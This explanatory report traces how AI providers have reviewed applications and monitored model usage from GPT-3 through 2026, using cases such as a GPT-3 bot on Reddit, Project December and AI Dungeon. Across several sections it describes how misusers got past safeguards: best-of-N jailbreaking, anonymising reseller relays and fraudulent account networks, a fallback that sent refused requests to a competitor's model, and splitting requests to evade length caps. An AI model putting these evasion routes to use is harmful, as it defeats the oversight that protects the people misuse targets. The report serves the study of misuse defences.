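# What application review and usage monitoring of AI models have caught and missed, from GPT-3 to 2026

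## How a provider can see and restrict the use of its model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Since 2020, several companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have kept them on their own computers and sold access over the internet. Each company publishes a usage policy, which sets rules on how its models may be used. It tries to enforce the policy by vetting applicants, limiting use, screening text, closing accounts and reporting on the misuse it finds. How well these measures work depends first on what the company can see.

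Most businesses reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets outside software send text to the model and get the answer back. The provider runs the model and controls access to it. The customer, a person or a firm, holds an account with the provider and may build an application on the model. End users are the people who use that application, and the provider may not know who they are.

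### Hosted and published models

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the file, run it on their own computers and retrain it until its safety features are gone. The developer cannot recall the file, and the people who first receive it can pass it on. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the alternative, in which people use the model as a tool without getting the file. The developer can then decide who uses the model and for what, monitor whether they follow the rules, cut off those who do not, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

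Attempts to partly restrict a model tend to fail once its files are published. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online could use the model in full.

Hosting also gives AI companies considerable power over other people's work, an objection Shevlane takes seriously. Shevlane thinks governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Publishing a model does not spread the power to make rules either, since each user can use the model but has no say over how others use it.

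When OpenAI opened an API to its GPT-3 models in June 2020, it gave three reasons for not publishing the weights (OpenAI, 2020). Selling access would pay for research, the models were too large for most firms to run, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. The third reason came from its experience with GPT-2, the previous model. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it listed malicious uses it could imagine, including generating misleading news articles and impersonating people online. It then released the model in stages, from small versions to large, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

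The main fear in those years was mass-produced disinformation. Researchers writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, found that readers could spot mistakes in machine-written news and still believe the story, and they warned that GPT-2 could increase the amount of such material. Another worry was malware, mainly in connection with Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of actors with a much wider range of aims than influence operations, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

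### One request, from end user to provider and back

A student using an application that answers school mathematics questions sees only its page, which may not even name the model behind the application.

The question goes first to the customer's server. The customer can see the student's login, earlier questions and payment details, if the application collects them. The customer's software inserts the question into a longer text, with instructions and sample answers meant to keep the model on mathematics. It then sends this text to the provider with an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer's account.

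The provider receives the wrapped text and the key. It can read the customer's instructions as well as the question, and it knows which account is paying, how many requests that account makes and at what hours. Shevlane points out that the provider could therefore notice if a customer's narrow chatbot became more open-ended than the customer had promised. It does not learn the student's name unless somebody sends it. A classifier, here a model that scores text for signs of forbidden use, may check the prompt before the main model answers and the answer before it is sent back. By default, OpenAI keeps an abuse monitoring log for up to 30 days, which may include the prompt, the answer and the classifier's output.

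The provider sends the answer back to the customer, whose software can edit, store or discard it before the student reads anything. The provider cannot see what happens to the text after that, and it sends out a homework answer in the same way as a message meant for a fraud victim.

A provider can miss misuse even when it has a complete log. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an app studio used Anthropic's model Claude to write messages from thousands of invented people on more than 20 dating apps, while advertising the service as fully human. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Anthropic could read every exchange, but none of them showed the deception.

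In ChatGPT or the Claude app, the provider deals with the end user directly rather than through a customer. It holds the user's account but still knows only what the person chose to enter at sign-up.

### What narrows the provider's view

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier keep their text. Providers offer them zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after handling the request. Classifiers still run on each request as it passes, but the provider has no record of earlier requests to compare it with. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing checks for such customers examine each interaction individually, while some serious risks become visible only across several.

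Aleah Houze, the company's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest engineer. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a more mechanical case, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through.

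On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require 30-day data retention for business customers using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It expected the rule to be unpopular and to hurt its business if competitors did not follow. In August, OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing, which runs automated checks on stored conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of the activity but cannot read the text.

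Anthropic soon announced something similar. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which logs can sit in the customer's own cloud account, and automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer's staff. This suits a bank worried about a thief using its API key. It would do much less against a customer who deliberately misused the model, so its effectiveness depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts. While Anthropic builds the system, it lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, according to its *Covered Models*. For everyone else, 30-day retention remains the default.

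Zero retention has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, regardless of the customer's settings. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer on specific models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

A developer also sees less of how its model is used when customers reach it through a cloud partner, because the partner does the monitoring. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through its cloud and states that prompts and answers there are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft runs the filters, and its employees review suspicious samples. Customers can apply to have storage and human review switched off, but Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" if they do.

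When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, customers who used it through Amazon's service, Bedrock, had to agree to send their text to Anthropic for retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores the text, reviews what its classifiers flag and shares none of it with the model's maker. The company that knows most about how people misuse its model may therefore have no access to the conversations, and a pattern of misuse spread over two clouds may not look suspicious in either.

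A reseller relay passes many users' requests to a model through accounts that do not reveal who the users are. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes another network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed suspect traffic with ordinary requests. In such cases, the provider may have all the text and still be unable to tell which requests came from the same person.

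### The controls in order of time

A provider can vet applicants before they send any prompts. In 2020 OpenAI required a production review before any application built on GPT-3 could go live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse. Vetting can stop a bad plan, but it relies heavily on what the applicant chooses to disclose.

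Limits on use apply from the first request. A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time, and a quota caps the total. Both make large-scale abuse slower and more expensive, at least until the abuser opens more accounts, but neither detects it. OpenAI also capped the length of answers for a while, because its staff expected people to misuse the model to write long propaganda articles. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and the staff came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger.

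Classifiers run during a conversation. They can block an answer, or let it through and flag it for later review. They are the only control described here that can act on the content of a request before any harm follows, but they have to rely on the text they are given.

Investigation starts afterwards, usually from a flag, and lets people connect activity that a classifier scored piece by piece. To trace networks of false accounts, Anthropic compared internet addresses, payment methods, and the timing and technical data of requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. For business customers covered by its retention rule, Anthropic allows only a small set of approved reviewers to read conversations, and each time they do is recorded in a log they cannot alter. It deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, so an investigator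 who becomes suspicious later than that may have little left to read.

The provider can then slow an account down, ask the customer for an explanation, or ban the account. Amazon, for instance, emails questions to the address on the account and may suspend customers who do not reply. A banned customer may return with another account. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, and the operator was back within days.

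Providers sometimes follow up a finding with a referral, passing information about the user to the police or another authority. The law requires American providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. In other cases the provider often has to decide for itself whether to make a referral, and Anthropic writes that it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate".

The last step is publishing a threat report, in which the provider describes misuse it found and the accounts it banned, partly so that other companies can recognise the same people. Anthropic chooses cases that are notable and new and warns that they are not typical, so the cases in such a report do not show how common each kind of misuse is on the platform.

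### Counting what the controls catch

The base rate, precision and recall together describe how well a control performs. Suppose 50 of a provider's 10,000 accounts misuse the model. The base rate, the share of all accounts that misuse the model, is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. A classifier flags 200 accounts, and 40 of those misuse the model. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that misuse the model, is 40 in 200, or 20%. Its recall, the share of misusing accounts that it flags, is 40 in 50, or 80%.

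Recall doesn't measure how quickly misuse is detected. Suppose the classifier blocked the answer in 25 of the 40 cases it detected. In the other 15, the model answered, the flag went into a queue, and staff closed the accounts three weeks later, so those users had three weeks of help. Recall would still be 80% if all 40 had been detected late.

Users can continue a project after a provider blocks one of their requests. The virologists' platform came to light because Anthropic's classifier had blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators then learned that the platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

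That leaves ten accounts that the classifier never flagged. A tip from another company or a police inquiry may later expose one or two of them, but the rest carry on and appear in no report. A real provider does not know that there are ten. It can measure precision by reading what its classifier flagged, but recall and the base rate depend on the total amount of misuse, which it can only estimate, for example by having people read a random sample of unflagged traffic. A provider that has kept no text cannot go back and draw that sample.

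## OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI first tried to prevent misuse of GPT-3 by deciding in advance who could use the model and what they could build with it. The API opened on June 11, 2020 as a private beta, so developers had to apply and wait for an invitation. OpenAI wrote that it could not foresee every consequence of the technology, so it would start small. It promised to cut off obviously harmful uses, such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (passing off an organised campaign as the views of ordinary people).

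Flowrite, a start-up with an email-writing tool, wrote in *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* that the application form was fairly simple and basically asked only how the applicant might use the API. By late August OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications, and four months after the launch it was still choosing whom to invite.

Developers invited to use GPT-3 could experiment with it, but they had to pass a second check, the production review, before their application could go live. According to *Going live*, part of a 2021 Packt handbook for GPT-3 developers, OpenAI treated an application as live once it served the model's output to more than five people, including colleagues. A developer who went live without approval could lose the API key without warning and be permanently blocked.

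### What reviewers asked

For each application, reviewers asked whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, warned that OpenAI judged every application case by case, so the only way to find out whether it would allow one was to submit it. OpenAI did publish guidelines, which defined safety broadly and listed harms ranging from death and injury to distress and misinformation.

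A key factor was whether an application was open-ended, which OpenAI defined as letting users easily generate large amounts of text from any prompt they liked. An application that continues whatever the user types is much riskier than one with a narrow task, because it gives people who never applied to OpenAI most of what GPT-3 can do. Viable, one of the early customers, had a narrow task. Its software summarised customers' complaints from a company's surveys, support tickets and reviews, and would have been of little use to a propagandist.

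Developers could make an application safer by having a person check the text before anyone used it, restricting who could sign up, keeping the application to one subject, filtering or editing the model's answers, limiting the length of inputs and outputs, or monitoring what users did. OpenAI also reserved the right to cut off an application if its safeguards against misuse by users were too weak, even if the developer meant no harm.

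OpenAI's pre-launch review form indicates what information reviewers had. The developer supplied a LinkedIn profile, a company and a website, summarised the application in no more than five lines and estimated how much text it would need. The developer also had to provide a video showing each feature handling several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. The form also asked for the maximum length of inputs and outputs, a description of the users and the measures against misuse. OpenAI typically responded within two business days by approving the application, refusing it or asking for more information.

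Two days is little time to judge how strangers will behave. Reviewers watched a video made by the developer, who also chose the inputs shown in it. By March 2021, OpenAI was also monitoring for signs of misuse and red-teaming applications (attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses).

### Length caps, quotas and the volume of text

OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) lists safety measures that developers needed before going live, such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or human checks. The guidelines also capped the length of text, measured in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones. A tool that completed a user's writing could add at most 30 tokens at a time, or about two sentences. OpenAI sometimes approved summarising tools if they limited input to a paragraph, or 150 tokens, and used its content filter.

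In the forum thread *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer asked whether the 150-token cap applied to everything a user submitted or to each API request. After some replies, the developer concluded that splitting a 600-token text into four requests might be acceptable. If so, the cap limited the size of each request but did little to limit what a user could get done.

Quotas limited each customer's total use. An undated copy of OpenAI's guide *Production best practices* gives a limit of $120 a month, which customers had to ask OpenAI to raise. At the prices on the review form, $100 bought just under 1.7 million tokens from davinci, the most expensive model listed. Quotas were also useful because developers of fast-growing applications had to go back to OpenAI and explain what they were doing.

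The content filter classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. OpenAI set it to err on the side of caution, accepting more false alarms, and so lower precision, in the hope of better recall.

By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and tens of thousands of developers were building on the platform. The models were producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, or about 15 million per application if all of them came from those 300. A small staff could review the applications one by one but could not read everything they produced. The review therefore assessed each application's design, while filters, monitoring and the developer had to deal with how people used it.

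### The bot on Reddit

Murat Ayfer, a programmer in Vancouver, made Philosopher AI, a website where visitors typed in a subject and GPT-3 wrote a short philosophical text about it. The site was open to the public by August 2020, when The Next Web's *This Philosopher AI has its own existential questions to answer* (2020) made fun of it for avoiding controversial questions.

A few weeks later, a GPT-3 bot called thegentlemetre began answering questions on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reported on October 7 that the account had posted about once a minute for more than a week. Many of the posts were harmless, and the most popular was a story about people living in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. When somebody asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot wrote that parents,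 teachers and friends had kept it alive. The answer received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

People discovered the bot after a Reddit user asked how anybody could write so many long, deep posts so quickly, according to The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week*. Philip Winston, a software engineer, saw the question, read the account's posts and thought they resembled GPT-3's writing. He raised this on a GPT-3 forum, where a user called Wiskkey recognised the style of Philosopher AI. One comment, about the fictional monster Cthulhu, still had the label "Phil. AI:" in the middle of the text. Wiskkey told Ayfer, who confirmed that the posts came from the site and suspected that a bot was generating them automatically. "The bot detection seems to be broken," Ayfer said, and promised to fix it immediately. The account stopped posting, but hundreds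 of its messages stayed up.

The Next Web's account doesn't give OpenAI any part in the discovery or the repair, and it doesn't report whether Philosopher AI had passed the production review. Philosopher AI had been running openly on GPT-3 for at least six weeks. It steered away from sensitive subjects and tried to detect bots, which were the sort of safeguards that reviewers looked for. One of these safeguards broke, and apparently nobody responsible for checking noticed.

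A stricter review probably would not have helped. Reviewers asked who the end users were, and no developer would have listed a script that copies questions from Reddit. OpenAI's rule on deception did not quite fit the case either. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a thread started by Harish, an OpenAI staff member said that applications did not have to name GPT-3. The guidelines only barred applications that misled end users into thinking a human had written the answers. Visitors to Philosopher AI knew they were reading an AI's answers, and the people who were fooled were Reddit users who had never used the application.

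OpenAI's logs would probably not have looked alarming. The requests came from a known customer, included that customer's usual instructions and were mostly about everyday subjects. One request a minute is a lot for a person but very little for a public website. Spotting the bot required either telling one visitor's requests from another's, which the developer was much better placed to do, or seeing the posts on Reddit, where outsiders found them.

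### Project December

Project December appears never to have gone through the review. Its author, Jason Rohrer, a video game designer in California, had first built the chat program around GPT-2. Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation* (2021), a San Francisco Chronicle article, describes how he moved it to GPT-3. One of his overseas Twitter followers sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta, which he was not supposed to have. In the summer of 2020 he connected it to a public website and sold accounts for $5. Anyone who paid could chat with GPT-3, while tens of thousands of people were still waiting for OpenAI to give them access.

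Users could talk to ready-made characters, such as a friendly companion called Samantha, or create their own from a short description and a sample of the character's speech. In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used old text messages to create a character based on his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died eight years earlier. His first conversation with it lasted ten hours, and he had shorter ones over several months.

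Sources disagree about whether OpenAI had approved the site. Fagone's account is more convincing because it describes specifically how Rohrer got access. The Algorithmic Bridge's *When AI Can Revive the Dead* says OpenAI had let the site go live, but bases this on the company's policy that every project needed its consent, which doesn't show that the policy was followed. If Fagone is right, OpenAI saw requests from a tester it had admitted itself and had no application on file to compare them with.

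The site ran on GPT-3 for about a year. After the Chronicle published Fagone's article on July 23, 2021, the site became popular and Rohrer asked OpenAI for a larger quota. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) reports that within days of the article, OpenAI raised concerns that people could train their chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. It is unclear whether the article or the quota request prompted this. OpenAI had some warning of the article, because a spokesperson had already declined to provide anyone for an interview. None of these accounts suggests that a classifier or a routine check had flagged the site.

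In an email quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI acknowledged that some users had found value in Project December. Rather than ban Rohrer outright, it offered to help bring the application into line with its rules, on three conditions. The application would have to drop the feature Barbeau had used, which let users create their own characters. It would also have to block sensitive topics with a filter and monitor conversations for toxic language with an automated tool.

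Rohrer refused. He argued that adults can choose to talk to a machine for their own purposes, and that such a conversation is about the most private one a person can have, since nobody else takes part. He also objected that a program has to understand language to judge whether a text is safe, and that the only program able to do so was GPT-3, the system OpenAI was worried about.

The privacy argument has some force, especially for someone in mourning. Rohrer weakened it by conceding that other users had probably made sexually explicit characters and that he did not want to involve himself in what they did. That left nobody responsible for how people used the site, although OpenAI's rules gave the developer that responsibility. The technical objection was fair in 2021, when OpenAI's filter was producing many false alarms, but it supported building better classifiers as much as it supported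 having none.

On September 1, 2021, Rohrer announced on Twitter that OpenAI had sent him "Samantha's death sentence". OpenAI cut off his access to GPT-3, and Samantha ran on weaker models for a while until Rohrer shut the chatbot down, on September 11 according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The ban covered GPT-3, but OpenAI had no control over the older models it had already published.

### Complaints from developers who followed the rules

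Many developers did apply for approval, and some of them complained on OpenAI's forum that the process was arbitrary. One of the better documented complaints was about the 30-token cap. In *Content Completer requirements library*, a developer pointed out that the writing tool Conversion.ai generated about a paragraph at a time, some 70 tokens over the limit. Another user got 147 tokens out of a similar product, ShortlyAI, and thought it was basically a copy of the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out the model. The first developer asked whether OpenAI was helping to create monopolies if newcomers could not get the same exemption by meeting the same security standards.

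A member of OpenAI's staff replied that there could be "other mitigating factors", such as an approval that predated the current rules or OpenAI's work with selected partners to develop its guidelines. Some products also used other companies' models for certain features, and the rules didn't apply to those features.

This more or less conceded that the treatment was unequal. An old approval is a reason to give a company time to adapt, but it doesn't make 100 tokens of spam any less harmful. The partnerships were easier to defend, because OpenAI needed to know what would happen if it relaxed a rule, and testing that with a few customers is safer than testing it with everyone. But the experiments gave some firms a commercial advantage over their rivals.

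Other developers objected that the rules kept changing. According to its changelog, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit generators of Twitter and Instagram posts, and two weeks later it added detailed requirements for individual cases. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a developer reported that an application had stopped being allowed halfway through its development. The developer understood the reasons for rules against spam and deception but asked what harm a game character could do by saying something immoral. The developer also suspected that OpenAI banned romantic and sexual conversation to protect its reputation.

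OpenAI answered with a list of risks, including false medical information, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. The list didn't really address the game character or romance. Another developer in the thread gave a more telling example. Their team had built a general chatbot without OpenAI's content filter and asked it whether certain racist words were racist. The chatbot said they were not, however the team rephrased the question.

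In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer called jkane asked for examples of successful requests. A staff member replied that the review was mainly about safety rather than the merits of the idea, that OpenAI wanted to help people get approved, and that it tried to give feedback when it refused. Another developer still could not tell whether a borderline application was likely to pass or almost certain to fail. This developer also seemed to have found a way round the limit on summaries, by uploading a document to a different feature that answered questions about files and asking it for a summary.

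OpenAI had good reason to judge applications individually, since the same feature can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. But developers who can't predict the decision have to build their product before they learn whether it will be approved, which is a heavy burden for a small firm. Publishing a few anonymised decisions would have helped, but it would also have given people with bad intentions something to copy.

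### What OpenAI had learned by March 2022

In March 2022, after almost two years of reviewing GPT-3 applications, OpenAI said it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model. Some had misused it in ways OpenAI had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, such as the medical spam and racist role-play mentioned earlier.

The mistaken forecast slowed OpenAI's response to kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. OpenAI had designed its guidelines and its detection and response systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content and malware. Staff who find an account writing racist fantasies need to know whether that breaks a rule before they can close the account, and people building a classifier need a definition of what it should detect. OpenAI later built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It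 had found that some of these kinds of content were correlated with misuse.

OpenAI's findings on length caps largely supported the developers who had complained about them. In a pilot study of long-form writing, the caps made little difference to policy violations, which suggests that they burdened honest developers considerably while doing little for safety. The result doesn't prove that caps were useless against determined abusers, because OpenAI published no figures and the pilot involved only a small number of selected partners, who are likely to behave better than the average customer. The unequal treatment that developers resented may also have helped produce the evidence, since OpenAI needed some customers with permission to generate long text in order to make the comparison.

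OpenAI intended rate limits to curb spam and misleading content, and found that customers also liked them as a way to control their spending.

The figure of "hundreds of actors" is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not say whether it was counting customers, end users or both. Tens of thousands of developers were using the platform, so if every actor was a separate customer, roughly one in a hundred was caught misusing it. OpenAI also does not say how many cases were found through the review, the filter, its investigators or a complaint from outside. It was exploring ways to publish statistics on safety incidents that year, and it left open what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

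### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI phased out its requirements for advance permission, starting with the waitlist. On November 18, 2021, it let developers in supported countries sign up and start experimenting immediately, though it still reviewed applications before they went live. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to progress with safeguards, saying that newer models followed instructions better, developers had a free content filter, and the company could monitor for misuse. A few months later, it attributed the decision to greater confidence in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

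Without the waitlist, OpenAI would know much less about new users in advance, so it needed clearer rules about what they could do. On the same day, it set out nine categories of forbidden content, including hate, harassment, spam, deception and malware. Customers could not knowingly generate such content or let others do so. OpenAI said it was banning even acceptable uses of adult content for the time being, because its systems could not yet reliably tell them from harmful ones. Earlier that year, AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, had been found to produce sexual content involving children.

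OpenAI made its review lighter in 2022. In March it reorganised its guidelines under the name "App Review" and replaced the long pre-launch form with a simpler one. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), which OpenAI published that June with its competitors Cohere and AI21 Labs, still lists approving applications before launch as one way to enforce usage rules, alongside rate limits, content filtering and monitoring for unusual activity. It recommends that providers publish rules against material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and build systems to enforce them. It also recommends that they test their models, document known weaknesses, disclose what they learn about misuse, and treat the people who review model outputs decently.

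Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements supporting the recommendations. Percy Liang, who directed a research centre on foundation models at Stanford, praised the three companies that wrote them for taking a first step. But he wanted more people from universities, industry and civil society involved, because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result. The recommendations, which the companies called preliminary, set no minimum standard for any measure and no schedule for disclosing misuse, so a provider could endorse all of them without reviewing anything in advance.

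OpenAI moved in that direction on October 25, 2022, less than five months after the joint recommendations, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Developers still had to submit their applications, but they could launch without waiting for an answer as long as they complied with the rules. According to OpenAI's registration form, they also had to send end-user IDs, codes that let the company tell one user of an application from another. This addressed a weakness of the old system, because a bot that posted once a minute would have stood out on a site that gave each visitor a separate code.

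OpenAI dropped the registration requirement two weeks later, on November 9, and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. In the notice, quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, OpenAI said this would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers."

In March 2023, OpenAI listed the end of the review among its recent changes and again credited better automated monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* noted that the company also told reporters that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". That is a sensible reason to stop spending staff time on reviews, but it is little help in judging whether they worked. The approval rate might have been high because most developers were harmless, because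 the guidelines had put off the others, because developers had fixed their applications after a first refusal, or because reviewers had let bad applications through. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many approved applications OpenAI later had to shut down, a number it did not give.

Philosopher AI and Project December are better evidence for monitoring than for review. An outsider whom no reviewer could have foreseen misused Philosopher AI, and Project December's developer bypassed the review. Both cases went on as long as they did because nobody was watching the traffic closely enough. Unlike monitoring, though, review made developers think about misuse before they had customers to lose. OpenAI also learned from it what an application was supposed to do, which makes it easier to notice when the application starts doing something else.

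Developers also no longer had anyone to ask in advance whether an application was allowed. In the thread about the notice, the first question was whether OpenAI allowed applications in which users supply their own API keys. Participants could not find a definite answer and instead discussed how OpenAI might detect such applications, for example by noticing many different keys used from one internet address.

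OpenAI has since brought back advance approval for a few kinds of customer, alongside the 2026 schemes for vetting people who want restricted capabilities. Since November 20, 2026, any service that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models has needed prior approval. Applications that only use a model to power their own features, as nearly all of the 300 did in 2021, can still launch without approval.

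## AI Dungeon and the discovery of sexual content involving children, 2021

OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its content filters but exempted Latitude, a Utah start-up that was one of the best known. Latitude made AI Dungeon, a text adventure inspired by the tabletop game Dungeons & Dragons. The player types what a character does or says and the model writes what happens next, for as long as the player likes. In the spring of 2021, it emerged that some of the game's stories contained sexual content involving children.

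### A game with few limits

Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019 on GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published. Utah Business reports that the game had more than a million players within about six weeks. Sexual content appeared almost at once, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Some players wanted it, while others complained that the model generated it unprompted, for example when they tried to mount a dragon to travel. Nick Walton, Latitude's co-founder, acknowledged the problem on Reddit within days of the launch. In the game's early months, well before it used GPT-3, players also posted online that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes.

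Latitude added an optional safe mode, which removed model suggestions containing certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotic writing, because the model used more analogies and euphemisms. For a time in 2020, Latitude also tried a filter that replaced "rape" with "respect".

GPT-3 arrived in July 2020. AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* describes several weeks of work with OpenAI, during which Latitude fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on data from the game. Latitude called the result Dragon and offered it to paying players. People were using the game to try out GPT-3, so Latitude had GPT-2 write the first reply to any custom opening. Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), said this was to prevent "backdoor access to the OpenAI API". This helped protect OpenAI's waitlist but did not restrict what players wrote once a story was under way.

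OpenAI's reviewers considered open-ended applications risky, and AI Dungeon was one, since it continues whatever the player types. OpenAI nevertheless promoted the game as an example of what its models could do. Wired gives no reason why the game was exempt from the filters. Latitude later complained that the filters would have barred sex and fantasy violence, so the game might have been hard to run with them.

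In February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that Latitude was working on ways to constrain the model. He said he wanted to help players avoid content they disliked and was "not necessarily trying to clamp down on things". The magazine's reporter turned off safe mode and got an extremely graphic story the first time they played.

### Two accounts of the discovery

OpenAI told Wired that in April 2021 a new monitoring system detected players whose typed entries led the game to write sexual scenes with children, and that the company told Latitude to act at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that some moderation decisions are hard, "but not this one".

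Latitude gives a different account in *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 AI Dungeon help page. According to the page, Latitude learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and then approached OpenAI, which chose to change its content policy to prohibit them.

The two companies may have found the material independently. Latitude could see what players published in the game's public section, and OpenAI could also see the requests behind private stories. Their accounts of who raised the matter conflict, unless they are describing different conversations. OpenAI's version is stronger in that it dates from the time, and Latitude's spokesperson told Wired then that the company was making changes after OpenAI's warning. Latitude wrote its version two years later, after changing suppliers, in an apology to its players, but OpenAI also had a reason to credit its own monitoring.

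On either account, the game had been running on GPT-3 for months before the companies took general action. Latitude knew of some cases, because it had already banned individual players for generating sexual content featuring children. OpenAI's system was new, which suggests that for most of those nine months the company had no reliable way to notice such content.

Latitude's claim about the policy change is also disputed, since Utah Business reports that the stories already violated OpenAI's terms of service. If Latitude is right, OpenAI had no explicit rule against this content, even though Altman considered the decision about it easy.

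### What the leaked stories can show

Latitude declined to tell Wired how many adventures contained sexual content. The only detailed figures come from data exposed by a security flaw. On April 18, 2021, an engineer using the name AetherDevSecOps found that anyone could download players' unpublished adventures, at about 1,000 requests a minute. The engineer had reported the flaw before and Latitude had fixed it, but it had come back. This time, after telling Latitude, the engineer published a report, *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021), to put pressure on the company.

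The engineer had downloaded 343,000 adventures, all created within four days. He or she excluded multiplayer games, copied adventures, opening prompts, everything the model had written, and any adventures beyond a player's fifth. That left 188,000 adventures with 3.9 million entries typed by players. The engineer searched these entries for particular words, marking an adventure as explicit if it contained a word with only a sexual meaning and as "not safe for work" if it contained a more ambiguous one. About 59,100 adventures (31.4%) were marked explicit, and 87,300 (46.3%) were "not safe for work", a category that includes the explicit ones.

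The engineer called these figures lower bounds because the list of words was incomplete. Leaving out the model's text probably lowered them further, since the model often introduced sex itself. However, a single listed word marked an adventure of any length, so the figures include stories that only touched on sex as well as those mainly about it. They also count adventures rather than people, although the engineer then wrote of "almost half of the userbase".

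The analysis did not search for stories involving children, so it cannot show how many there were. If one in a thousand of the explicit adventures involved children, there would have been about 59 in four days, compared with almost 3,000 if one in twenty did. The published figures are consistent with either rate. Counting these stories would have required reading them, because a long adventure can include a child and an unrelated sex scene. The engineer reported deleting the data after compiling the statistics, so nobody can use that copy to check.

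Latitude allowed sexual stories about adults, and players started roughly 15,000 explicit adventures a day in this sample alone. Its filter had to pick out the forbidden stories from many permitted ones that used much the same vocabulary.

### The rushed filter

Latitude switched on a test filter on April 26 without telling players, who began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say." The next day, Latitude said the filter was meant to stop sexual content involving minors, including fantasy content. The company promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

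According to AI Dungeon's account, OpenAI had given Latitude a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's stricter filters. "The risk of getting shut down was real," Latitude writes. Latitude, which had about 20 employees, therefore had to quickly solve a problem that OpenAI, a much larger company, had not solved either.

The filter raised many false alarms. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, which the filter flagged right after the player used a swear word. The filter also stopped the same player, when playing as a mother, from hugging their children goodbye before work. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls the filter a blocklist, which would explain such mistakes, because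 "8-year-old" matches a pattern for a child's age even if the next word is "laptop". Vice also found that some players had posted screenshots of text that the filter missed but clearly should have flagged.

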